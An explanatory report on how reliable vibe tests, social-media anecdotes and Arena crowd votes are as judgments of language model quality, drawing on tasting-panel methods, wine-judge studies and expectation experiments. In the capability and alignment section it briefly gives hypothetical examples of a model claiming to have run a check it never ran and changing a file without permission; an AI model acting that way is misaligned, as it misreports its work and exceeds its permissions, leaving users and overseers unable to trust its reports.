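# How Reliable Are Informal and Crowd Judgments of Language Model Quality?

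## Three kinds of informal judgment and what makes a judgment reliable

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and nearly everyone who uses one forms an opinion of how good it is. Some people try the model on their own work, some read what strangers post about it, and some vote on public websites that show two answers without naming the models behind them. These judgments are informal because nobody fixes the questions in advance or has a key of right answers. The formal alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which a tester can run on many models.

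### Why one prompt gives different answers

A developer first trains a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then trains it to follow instructions. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One early draw can change the rest of the answer, so the same prompt may produce a sound proof on one run and a flawed one on another.

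Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software should always choose the most probable token, but in practice the output still varies. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, lists this variation among the known hazards of using a model as a measuring instrument, along with sensitivity to prompt formatting and changes in behaviour between versions that share a name.

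How much a model's answers to the same prompt vary depends partly on how the user reaches the model. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) had several OpenAI models rate metaphors on qualities such as familiarity in two independent sessions. Through the programming interface that software developers use, the two sets of ratings always correlated above 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. For GPT-4o mini in the ordinary ChatGPT window, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.91. These models are now old and the exact figures will have changed, but someone who tries a prompt once still sees only one of the answers the model could give.

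### Trials, anecdotes and votes

In a personal trial, called a vibe test, someone gives a model their own prompts and judges the answers by their own criteria. The practice is common, at least among technical users, and 82% of respondents to the survey in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had done it. Vibe testers may change the prompts and the criteria from one model to the next, whereas benchmark testers keep the questions and scoring rule the same. But vibe testers learn how a model handles the tasks they need done, which may not appear on any benchmark.

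A published anecdote is somebody else's trial, usually a screenshot or a short verdict on social media. With a benchmark, the tester reports the failures along with the successes, so the reader gets a rate. With an anecdote, the reader can't work out a rate, because they see one brilliant or ridiculous answer without knowing how many dull ones the person got before posting it.

The blind vote is the most organised of the three. On Arena, the largest crowd leaderboard, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and chooses the one that "best fits your needs", according to Arena's *How It Works*. Visitors can also declare a tie or reject both answers. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but Arena leaves those votes out.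 It feeds the rest into the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into one score for each language model.

Benchmark questions stay the same, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. By contrast, LMArena, as the company was then called, said in June 2025 that around 70% of its prompts each month were new. But a benchmark usually comes with correct answers, while an Arena voter has only an opinion about two pieces of text.

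Arena's voters do not know which model wrote which answer, and this blinding is one clear advantage over the other two kinds of judgment. Vibe testers and people who post screenshots nearly always know which model they are using.

### The size and standing of Arena

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The research group behind it gave it a separate website the following year (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024), and the project became LMArena. Its founders formed a company in April 2025. They dropped the "LM" on 28 January 2026, when the company counted more than 5 million monthly users.

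By June 2026 that number had doubled. In *$100M in eight months*, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The vote count covers the whole platform, which also ranks models for images, video, web development and search. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) showed 9,241,799 votes for the 427 models on its text leaderboard, about a ninth of the June total. This smaller count is still very large, and it is the relevant one for judging how much evidence supports the text ranking.

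Developers take the results seriously. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena also lets developers test unreleased models under codenames, and Zhang's *LMArena* (2025), a report for investors, described laboratories using these tests to pick the best of dozens of internal versions. Arena told its voters in 2025 that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released".

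Since September 2025 Arena has also sold detailed analyses of its users' feedback to AI developers and other businesses. Its January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms that use its evaluations, so Arena ranks some of the companies it works with. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, though customers pay by use, so the figure is not a total of fixed subscriptions. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. HedgeCo.Net's report, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), linked the deal to demand from companies that want help choosing between competing models.

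### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a judgment would come out the same if the same judge, or another one, repeated it. Validity is how far the judgment tracks the thing that people take it to measure. The two come from psychological testing, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out the classical way to express the first. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

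X = T + E  
reliability = variance of T ÷ variance of X

Reliability ranges from 0, where scores are all error, to 1, where they contain no error. In this theory, "true score" means the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions, which need not be accurate. If a judge always adds two points for a confident tone, those points are part of T, so the formula can't be used to detect a constant mistake.

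Validity depends on how the scores are used. Peh and colleagues explain that it belongs to the interpretation someone puts on a test result, which needs supporting evidence, and not to the test itself. Arena, for example, wrote in 2025 that its leaderboard is meant to show "which AI models people genuinely prefer". For that purpose a vote is close to a direct measurement, at least of the people who vote. A buyer who reads the same ranking as a list of the best models for tax law needs further evidence that the models voters prefer also tend to be better at tax law.

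Such an interpretation can fail because the judgment leaves out part of what it should measure. For example, somebody who tests a model only on poems learns little about how well it writes code. The interpretation can also fail because something irrelevant, such as length or a friendly manner, affects the score. Psychologists call the attribute a test is supposed to measure a construct, and they call these two failures construct under-representation and construct-irrelevant variance.

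Benchmarks suffer from both problems, so they are not a gold standard for assessing informal judgments. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and almost half had no argument or evidence for their validity. Gaps in coverage can be just as serious. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which dealt with a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without human help. Correcting a benchmark's errors makes it more reliable, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a reliable benchmark was never the goal.

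Many things that people ask of a chatbot, such as a condolence letter, have no right answer. Economists have a similar problem when they survey people about the value of a cleaner river, and Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrowed their methods to test language models. They gave models a published survey on water quality and checked whether the answers obeyed economic theory, for instance whether demand fell as the price rose. Two older models failed the most basic check at a household income of $75,000. The two newest passed every check of this kind that could be scored. Alexander and Kling conclude only that the newer models' answers are coherent, since coherent answers can still be wrong. The same limit applies to human voters whose preferences form a consistent order.

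### Capability and alignment

People who call a model "good" may mean that it is capable or that it is aligned. Capability is what the model can do, such as find the fault in a program or translate a contract. Alignment is how closely its behavior matches what its developers and users intend, whether or not anyone sees it. A very capable model can be less aligned than a much weaker one, for example if it claims to have run a check it never ran while the weaker one admits that it got stuck.

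The difference between capability and alignment matters for validity because a voter sees only the text of the answers. A voter who knows the subject can often judge capability from that text, for example by checking whether a translation is correct. Much of what counts as alignment may not appear there, such as whether the model changed a file without permission or how it behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Votes for the better answer were not designed to measure alignment. Arena added an Alignment Index in October 2026, alongside its older rankings.

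### Three properties of a good judge

Sensory science, the study of how people assess food, drink and other products, takes a more practical approach to reliability by testing the tasters. López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues (2019), in *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives*, describe a reliable taster as one who can tell the samples apart (discrimination), scores the same product consistently (repeatability) and agrees with the rest of the panel (agreement).

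Repeatability, discrimination and agreement are each insufficient alone. A taster who gives every olive a five has perfect repeatability but no discrimination. *Flavor Wheel Construction and Sensory Profile Description of Human Milk* warns that scores that hardly vary between repetitions may only mean that the panel cannot tell the samples apart. A taster can also discriminate between samples without agreeing with the rest of the panel. In *Investigating the Sensory, Nutritional, and Volatile Properties of Two Local Sweet Cherry*, one taster could distinguish the cherries by their bitterness but disagreed with the panel about it.

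A judge of language models who always prefers the longer answer would do well on all three checks. The judge would be perfectly repeatable, giving the same verdict on the same pair a week later, would discriminate between any two answers of different length, and would agree completely with every other judge who has the same habit. The verdict may still be wrong every time the shorter answer is correct.

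### Random error and shared bias

Random error is the part of a judgment's error that varies unpredictably from one occasion to the next. For example, a voter may misread a line, or a model may happen to give an unusually good answer. Averaging many judgments tends to cancel these errors because they point in different directions. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, so collecting four times as many halves it.

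Peh and colleagues give the corresponding formula for reliability, named after Spearman and Brown. If one judgment has reliability ρ, the average of k comparable judgments has reliability

kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose a single vote is mostly noise, with a reliability of 0.2. Combining ten such votes raises the reliability to 0.71, and combining a hundred raises it to 0.96. This is the simplest form of the argument for crowds, and it is a strong one, because many careless voters can together produce a very steady ranking.

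Telling two models apart takes many judgments when they are close in quality. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed large collections of human preferences and found that most comparisons have small margins, which need far more judgments to detect than researchers usually collect. When a small test ends in a draw, the likely explanation is often that there were too few judgments, and the models may well differ. This problem is much worse for a vibe tester with a dozen prompts than for those researchers.

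The value of extra judgments also depends on whether they cover more tasks or only add more judges. Peh and colleagues point out that in tests of human performance, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, and that only adding tasks, not examiners, fixes this. The same reasoning applies to a viral screenshot. Ten thousand people may agree that the answer is dreadful, but they have all judged one answer to one prompt. Arena's voters bring their own prompts, so the overall result depends much less on any single one.

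Shared bias is an error that many judges make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose two models are right equally often, but one writes longer answers, and voters' slight preference for length makes the longer answer win 55% of the time. After 100 votes, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with a tie. The uncertainty falls to about one point after 10,000 votes and a tenth of a point after a million, and the leaderboard shows a clear winner even though the models are equally accurate. The tally would look the same if the winner really were better by that margin, so somebody has to test the voters to find the bias, for example with pairs of answers that differ only in length.

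## What tasting panels show about human judges

Sensory scientists have tested judges for decades, because no instrument can measure how a biscuit tastes to the person eating it. When tasters say a new recipe is sweeter, the company needs to know whether they noticed a real change or were guessing. Several of the tests for this can be used when nobody knows the right verdict in advance, which makes them useful for judgments of language models too.

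### The triangle test

Suppose a brewer switches to a cheaper malt and wants to know whether drinkers can tell. If the brewer asks them, some will claim to notice a difference because they think they ought to. In a triangle test, the brewer gives each judge three coded glasses, two of one beer and one of the other, and asks for the odd one out. A judge who tastes no difference has to guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. The brewer uses all six possible serving orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB and BBA) equally often, so habitually picking the middle glass doesn't improve a judge's chances.

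With 36 judges, guessing alone would give about 12 correct answers. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's table *Triangle Test for Difference* lists 18 as the number needed for significance at the 5% level, which a panel of guessers would reach less than one time in twenty. The stricter 1% level takes 20.

If 18 of the 36 judges are right, it doesn't follow that half of them could taste the difference, because some were lucky. Suppose a share p of the judges perceive the difference and the rest guess:

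share correct = p + (1 − p) × 1/3  
p = (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.25

So about nine judges tasted the difference, and nine of the other 27 guessed right. In *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, Christensen gives this correction but warns that people almost never divide neatly into those who always perceive a difference and those who always guess. The same person may catch the cheaper malt in one round and miss it in the next. It is safer to read the 25% as the chance that a judge perceives the difference on any one try.

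Small panels can detect only large differences. In a worked example from FAO, a panel of 12 needs 8 correct answers to show a difference, which corresponds to half the panel perceiving it. A panel of 96 needs 41, which corresponds to only 14% perceiving it. So even if a dozen friends can't tell two beers apart, a third of the brewer's customers might still notice the difference.

Even when judges pass the triangle test, it also doesn't determine the size or direction of the difference, or which attribute is responsible, according to ISO (2021), the international standards body. A judge who correctly picks out the odd glass may not know which beer is better.

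### Measuring a difference in units of noise

Sensory scientists measure the size of a difference between two products with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The same beer tastes slightly different from sip to sip, because the judge's attention drifts and the last mouthful lingers. If someone could plot the sweetness that a judge perceives over many sips of one beer, the result would be roughly a bell curve, and a second beer would give a second curve. d′ is the distance between the two peaks divided by the standard deviation, which is assumed to be the same for both curves. When d′ is zero, the judge can't tell the beers apart. In *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, Bi and Kuesten (2025) call a d′ between 0.5 and 1.0 small and one between 1.0 and 2.0 moderate.

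When a judge has to name the sweeter of two samples, the probability of a right answer is

Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. The √2 appears because the judge compares two perceptions and each adds its own noise. A triangle test is harder. Nobody tells the judge what to look for, so the judge has to work out which two of three noisy perceptions lie closest together.

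Worked examples by Bi and Kuesten show how much the task matters. A d′ of about 1 corresponds to 76 correct answers out of 100 when judges pick the stronger of two samples, but only 42 out of 100 in a triangle test. A panel of 36 would therefore get about 15 triangles right on average, short of the 18 needed to show a difference. If the same people were asked which of two samples is sweeter, about 27 would be right, against 18 by guessing, even though their palates are no sharper. For the same reason, a claim that users can't tell two language models apart is hard to interpret without knowing what question the users had to answer.

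d′ also gives a sense of scale for close votes. If one model wins 55% of its votes against another, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.18, well below what Bi and Kuesten call small. The comparison is loose, because voters want different things from an answer and the noise in their votes is not purely perceptual. Still, a lead of this size is one that most individual voters would have trouble seeing.

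### How panel leaders check trained tasters

Members of a trained panel score each product on a list of attributes, such as bitterness or firmness, and somebody then has to check the scores for problems. In the olive study by López-López and colleagues, 14 panelists scored eight kinds of black olive on 33 attributes in three sessions. They had trained for an hour twice a week for two months, then practised with the scoring scale for another month. To limit the influence of neighbours and labels, each sat in a separate booth and received olives in glasses marked with random three-digit codes.

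The researchers used analysis of variance, a method that splits the variation in scores into parts with different sources:

score = product + judge + session + product × judge + product × session + judge × session

The panel exists to find the product effect. If the effect for an attribute is large compared with the noise, the panel as a whole can tell the olives apart on that attribute. The olive panel could do this for 12 attributes, including skin colour, firmness and saltiness. On the others, either the olives were alike or the panelists couldn't detect the difference, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

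A judge effect occurs when some people consistently give higher scores than others. López-López and colleagues found it for every attribute, but it does little harm. A judge who adds a point to every olive's score still ranks the olives in the same order, and the analyst can subtract each judge's average before comparing the olives.

An interaction between product and judge is more worrying, because the judges may disagree about which olive has more of an attribute. One panelist gave the highest score for red skin to an olive that another placed second from the bottom. But the interaction can also arise when two judges agree on the order and one uses a wider range of the scale, so the analyst has to look at the individual scores before deciding who needs more training.

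The terms with "session" in them measure repeatability. The olive panel's average scores did not drift between sessions on any attribute. Individual panelists were less consistent. One scored the redness of the flesh very high in the first session and low in the second, but the panel's average largely hid the change.

*Development of the lexicon, trained panel validation and sensory profiling* (Talens, Lago and colleagues, 2024) reports similar checks on eight judges of plant-based meatballs. Over 13 one-hour sessions, the judges drew up 14 attributes, learned to score them and then compared a new recipe with a commercial one. The product–judge interaction was not significant for most attributes, which Talens and colleagues took as good agreement. This is fairly weak evidence of agreement, because a test with only eight judges can easily miss a real disagreement, and the standard they followed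 recommends at least 12.

The agreement also came partly from the training. The judges discussed what each word should mean and practised until they agreed on how strongly the commercial meatballs showed each attribute. This is sensible if the aim is to get eight people to measure in the same way. But their later agreement can't count as eight independent confirmations, because they had learned the scale together.

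### Describing and liking

Training is also why sensory scientists normally don't ask a trained panel what it likes. After three months of practice, a panelist notices the fibrousness of an olive, which most people who buy olives never think about. A dozen employees of a research institute are also too few, and too unusual, to represent the public. So a small trained panel usually describes the products, and a much larger group of untrained consumers reports how much they like them. Untrained people know best what they enjoy, but they describe products poorly because each has their own idea of what "chewy" means.

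Researchers sometimes blur this division. In *Investigating the Sensory, Nutritional, and Volatile Properties of Two Local Sweet Cherry*, the eight trained assessors who described the cherries also rated how much they liked them overall, giving one variety 9.07 out of 10 and the other 8.05. The preferences of eight trained Italian tasters are poor evidence of what will sell.

The two kinds of panel can still help each other. If consumers split evenly between two products, the products may taste alike, or half the consumers may strongly prefer one and half the other. ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, from a network of sensory research institutes, recommends a descriptive panel as the next step. If the trained tasters find clear differences, the consumers probably fall into two groups, and the product might do well with one of them. An even vote between two language models is ambiguous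 in the same way. Programmers may favour one and novelists the other, and an average over both groups would hide that difference.

Consumers also report preferences where none should exist. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 people pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. When the samples were potato chips and the form had a single "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it, and the rest reported a preference. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did. When the form offered two or three ways of expressing no preference, the share rose to as much as 60% for the same chips.

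In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues treat this effect as well established and compare results from real pairs with results from identical pairs, which serve as a placebo. Jeon and colleagues recommend much the same. Identical pairs give a better baseline than assuming that people without a preference will say so.

False preferences distort an average only to a limited extent. If people pick one of two identical chips at random, their picks cancel out over a large group. If they tend to pick whichever chip comes first, the picks cancel only when each product comes first equally often. Single choices and the number of ties are harder to interpret. Someone who votes for one of two chatbot answers may have seen no real difference between them, and the share of voters who declare a tie may depend on how the buttons are worded.

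### Hidden duplicates in wine judging

The people in the potato chip studies had no special skill. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested expert judges from 2005 to 2008 with hidden triplicates. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, three of which were poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

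About 10% of the judges kept the three pours within a single medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so a competition may be better at weeding out bad wine than at picking the best. Hodgson ran an analysis of variance on every panel and found that only about half based their awards solely on the wine's quality.

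These results are embarrassing for the competition, but they don't show that the judges were guessing. Giving three glasses out of 30 nearly the same score is hard, so the judges' consistency should be compared with what chance would produce. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) made this comparison for four tastings and found that judges rate duplicates more alike than chance would explain. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds within two ranks.

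*Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) found a similar pattern in how well wine judges agree with each other. It analysed the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with the others', but about 10% of the judges gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random numbers. A competition that averages its judges' scores can tolerate a few such judges, but a winemaker who relies on one judge's opinion can't know whether that judge is one of them.

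Ashton's review of earlier research, *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012), put the average correlation between a judge's repeated scores for the same wine at about 0.5. This correlation is an estimate of the judge's reliability. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The scores of two judges who each have a reliability of 0.5 can therefore correlate at 0.5 at most, even if the judges have identical tastes. A single judge's scores could correlate with even a perfect measure of wine quality at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71.

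Testing judges with duplicates and keeping the consistent ones works only if a judge who is consistent about one wine is consistent about others. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* tested this on members of the American Association of Wine Economists, who tasted a Sauvignon Blanc and a Pinotage three times each, without knowing they were repeated, along with five other wines of each grape. People who scored the repeated Sauvignon Blanc reliably also tended to score the other Sauvignon Blancs reliably. For Pinotage, there was almost no link. Judges in other fields may also be consistent only on some subjects, so a person who judges computer code consistently may be erratic about medical advice.

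### What averaging does for weak judges

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average, and a very weak judge is a good test of it. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.08, then 8% of the variation in that judge's scores comes from real differences between the products and 92%, or 11.5 times as much, is error. Averaging the scores of k such judges doesn't change the variance from real differences, but it divides the error variance by k if the judges' errors are independent.

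With ten judges, the error falls from 11.5 times the signal to 1.15 times, and the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.15), or 0.47. With fifty judges, the error falls to 0.23 times the signal, and the reliability rises to 0.81. Each further gain requires adding more judges than the last, and the panel needs about 104 judges to reach 0.90.

A large real-world consumer panel had a reliability very close to 0.08. Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026), in *TASTEBENCH*, analysed ratings of 215 plant-based foods collected by NECTAR, a nonprofit that runs tasting panels. Untrained consumers rated how similar each product was to the meat or dairy food it imitates, and every product received at least 100 ratings. Agreement between panelists was 0.077 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

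Thomas and colleagues also checked how often each panelist's ratings put two products in the same order as the average ratings of the other panelists. The median panelist agreed with the others on 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a quarter of cases, the panelist did no better than chance.

The panel's average was far more consistent than its individual members. When the panel was split in two and the halves were compared, the split-half reliability of the rankings was 0.825. If a product has 100 ratings, each half contains fifty, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.81 for fifty judges from an alpha of 0.077. The two figures didn't have to match this closely, because alpha only approximates the reliability that the formula requires and Thomas and colleagues worked with rankings. But averaging clearly produces consistent results, as the formula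 predicts, even when real judges barely agree.

Many small food companies can't afford a panel of this size. Thomas and colleagues report that outsourced consumer tests cost $18,000 to $85,000, and that companies with little money often rely on three to five untrained employees instead. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.08, five judges together have a reliability of 0.30. Five colleagues who try a new language model and compare notes are in much the same position, although nobody knows whether a single judge's reliability is as low for language models as it is for vegan cheese.

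One panelist's opinion carries so little information that a computer can match its accuracy without tasting the products. The best system in the study combined Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, with a statistical model trained on the panel's ratings of other products. Using only each product's ingredient list, nutrition label, photographs and chemical composition data, it ordered 66% of the same pairs correctly.

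"Correctly" here means in agreement with the average panelist, because there is no other standard. The panelists also came from only two American cities and had passed a screening, so diners elsewhere might disagree with their average, no matter how large the panel was.

### From food to chatbot answers

In the terms of sensory science, Arena voters are untrained consumers in a paired preference test. Nobody screens them or teaches them a shared vocabulary. Researchers can use the same tests on these voters as on tasters, with little change. They can measure repeatability by showing a reader the same pair of answers again a week later, or present two copies of one answer as a placebo, as Jeon and colleagues did with potato chips. They can also test the leaderboard by entering one model under two names.

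The comparison with tasting panels fails because a language model's output varies. ISO limits the triangle test to homogeneous products, meaning that every sample of beer A is the same as every other. Three pours from one bottle meet this condition well enough, but three replies from one language model to the same prompt do not. A user who calls a model brilliant on Monday and useless on Tuesday may be a consistent judge who received two different answers. To test the judge, a researcher has to show the same saved text twice. If the researcher runs the prompt again instead, a change in rating could come from either the judge or the model.

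The cost of asking many people about a single answer can be calculated. Let A be the variance in quality between a model's answers and J the variance of a judge's error. If m answers each go to k different judges, the error variance of the overall average is

A ÷ m + J ÷ (m × k)

Suppose A and J are both 1. If 100 judges all read the same answer, the error variance is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so nearly all the effort is wasted. If each judge reads a different answer, the error variance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A food company can make A close to zero and focus on adding tasters, but someone evaluating a language model needs more answers first.

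Taste also differs from many of the things people ask of a language model because a majority can't be wrong about what it enjoys. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid whatever its readers think of it. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding independent judges to a majority vote on such a question helps only if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose eleven people independently decide which of two proofs is valid. If each has a 65% chance of being right, their majority is right 85% of the time. If the flawed proof is more persuasive and each person has only a 35% chance, the majority is right 15% of the time, and adding people lowers that further.

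Consistency checks would not reveal the problem, just as they would miss a judge who always prefers the longer answer. But where a right answer exists, a researcher can test the judges directly, for instance by pairing a sound proof with a well-written but faulty one and counting how many readers choose the faulty one. Hodgson had no right answers to test against at the wine competition, so he could check only whether the judges agreed with themselves and with each other.

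## Experiments on expectation and blinding

The wine judges in Hodgson's trials tasted without seeing the bottles, but most people who judge a language model know its name, and often its price and its developer's claims about it. An expectation effect is a change in a verdict caused by something the judge heard or believed beforehand. Sensory scientists measure it by having the same people rate the same product three times.

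### Three ratings of the same product

For the blind rating (B), people taste the product with no information about it. For the expected rating (E), they read the label and estimate how much they would like the product, without tasting it. For the informed rating (I), they taste it with the label in front of them. The difference I − B shows how far the label changed the verdict, and dividing it by E − B gives the share of the expectation that survived tasting:

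share carried over = (I − B) ÷ (E − B)

Sensory scientists call it assimilation when the rating moves toward the expectation (a positive share) and contrast when it moves away (a negative share). In a case of contrast, someone who expects a treat and gets something mediocre may rate it lower than they would have with no expectations.

*The Power of Information* (Klimczak, Klensporf-Pawlik and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 77 people in Poznań, mostly young adults, who rated a dairy yogurt and four plant-based ones on a nine-point scale. The label information was the ingredient list and nutritional values.

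| Yogurt | Blind | Expected | Informed | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy | 6.39 | 7.16 | 7.04 | 0.84 |
| Coconut | 5.10 | 5.85 | 5.80 | 0.93 |
| Oat | 4.91 | 4.51 | 4.70 | – |
| Soy | 3.78 | 5.07 | 3.48 | −0.23 |
| Cashew | 3.30 | 5.42 | 3.73 | 0.20 |

The dairy and coconut yogurts show assimilation. The label raised expectations by about three-quarters of a point, and nearly all of the increase remained after tasting. The cashew label raised expectations by more than two points, but the informed rating was not significantly higher than the blind one. Soy ended slightly below its blind rating, as it would under contrast, although that difference was not significant either. (For oat, the label made no significant difference to expectations, so the share means little.)

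Seeing the label never changed a yogurt's rating by more than 0.7 points, while the best and worst yogurts were 3.1 points apart in the blind tasting. In *Comparison of volatile aroma compounds and consumer perception*, Korean consumers likewise rated domestic milk above imported milk both with and without the packaging, and seeing the packaging significantly raised only one brand's rating, from 6.87 to 7.25. A label can therefore strongly affect how people compare two similar products while hardly affecting how they compare a good product with a bad one.

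Average ratings are safer evidence here than classifications of individual tasters. Klimczak and colleagues also classified each taster, and for the cashew yogurt they counted 39 people who assimilated and 16 who showed contrast. They counted a person as assimilating whenever the expected and informed ratings were both above, or both below, the blind rating. If people chose all three ratings at random, the blind rating would be the highest or lowest two times out of three, so they would seem to assimilate twice as often as they showed contrast.

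A common alternative has the same problem. It plots each person's I − B against their E − B and treats a positive slope as assimilation. *Winemaking Byproducts as Source of Antioxidant Components* (Proserpio, Fia and colleagues, 2020) reports slopes of 0.65 to 0.84 for three beetroot purees. Because the blind rating appears in both differences, equal, independent noise in the three ratings would give a slope of 0.5 even with no expectation effect. On average, information about health and sustainability raised expectations for the purees by 5.9 points out of 100, but only 1.3 points remained after tasting.

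Contrast is most likely when the mismatch is large and obvious. Vanek, Zhuang and Larsen (2026), in *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels*, describe an earlier experiment in which people found a bitter breath freshener even nastier after being told it was Japanese candy. In their own experiment, 40 people tasted ten foods, including tuna yoghurt and beef steak ice cream, under fitting, misleading or neutral names. Sweet names for savoury foods raised expected pleasantness, and ratings dropped sharply after tasting. Savoury names for sweet foods had a weaker effect on pleasantness, so the strength of the contrast can vary even when the mismatch is blatant.

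A simpler design gives people one product under several labels, so any difference in the ratings must come from the labels or from chance. Carvalho, de Sousa and Nadaleti (2026), in *Label Information About Fermentation Processing Affects Consumers' Sensory and Hedonic Judgements*, served 180 coffee drinkers the same coffee three times. The drinkers expected an acidity of 7.0 out of 10 when the bag said "fermentation" and 4.0 when it didn't mention processing. After tasting, they rated it 6.3 and 4.6, so the gap shrank from 3.0 points to 1.7. They also liked the "fermentation" coffee less, rating it 6.4 against 7.0.

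### The same models under different descriptions

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with language models. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each person one of six models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. Within each family, the researchers called the models bottom, middle and top tier.

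Each participant saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 people the page described the model they were about to use (matched), for another 54 it described a better model from the same family (oversold), and for the last 54 it described a worse model (undersold). The reasoning and creativity scores came from Arena's rankings, so the pages resembled what a real user might read before trying a model.

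The participants then worked with the model on three tasks, for at least five minutes each. They tried to recreate a target image, wrote a persuasive message for a sales job application, and invented funny phrases to fit strings of letters. The best submission on each task earned $10. Before and after the session, participants gave the model one rating for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence.

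| Description | Usefulness and ease of use before the tasks (1–5) | Intelligence before the tasks (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups' ratings differed moderately, by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. After the tasks, the oversold participants had lowered their ratings and the undersold participants had raised theirs, but Morabito and colleagues report that a smaller gap remained. Ratings in the matched group also fell slightly, so even an accurate description may have led people to expect slightly too much.

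The quality of the work depended on the real model. GPT-5 graded every submission from 1 to 5, and each step up in the real model's tier raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the described tier raised it by 0.14, which was not significant (p = 0.276). The p-value implies a plausible range of about −0.11 to 0.39 for this effect. The experiment found no significant benefit from overselling the model, but it can't exclude a modest one.

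Morabito and colleagues then looked for factors associated with a change in a participant's ratings. They used standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations the rating change rises when another measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the submitted work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
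| Gain in confidence at working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The two coefficients for quality were not significant, but the other four were (p < 0.001). So people thought better of the model when it met their expectations or they became more confident, whether or not they produced better work. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' evaluations measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself".

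### How much the experiment supports

The initial gap is the best-supported result, at least for intelligence. Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. With two ratings, a simple correction halves the significance threshold to 0.025. The difference in intelligence (p = 0.0009) would easily meet it, but the difference in usefulness (p = 0.029) would not. The paper's procedure section places the first survey before the landing page, but the analysis treats the first ratings as a response to the page. If the survey did come first, the page can't have caused the gap. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, so the description is probably imprecise.

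The evidence that the gap persisted is weaker, because the main text has no significance test of the ratings after use. It reports that ratings fell after use if the page had oversold the model and rose if it had undersold it, with larger changes for more misleading pages. The same pattern would appear if everyone had ended up with the same opinion, since the ratings that started furthest from that opinion would have changed the most.

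The oversold group also used weaker models. Two-thirds of its participants had a bottom-tier model and none had a top-tier one, while the reverse was true of the undersold group. If the oversold group really did still give higher ratings at the end, the effect of the description is larger than the gap in ratings.

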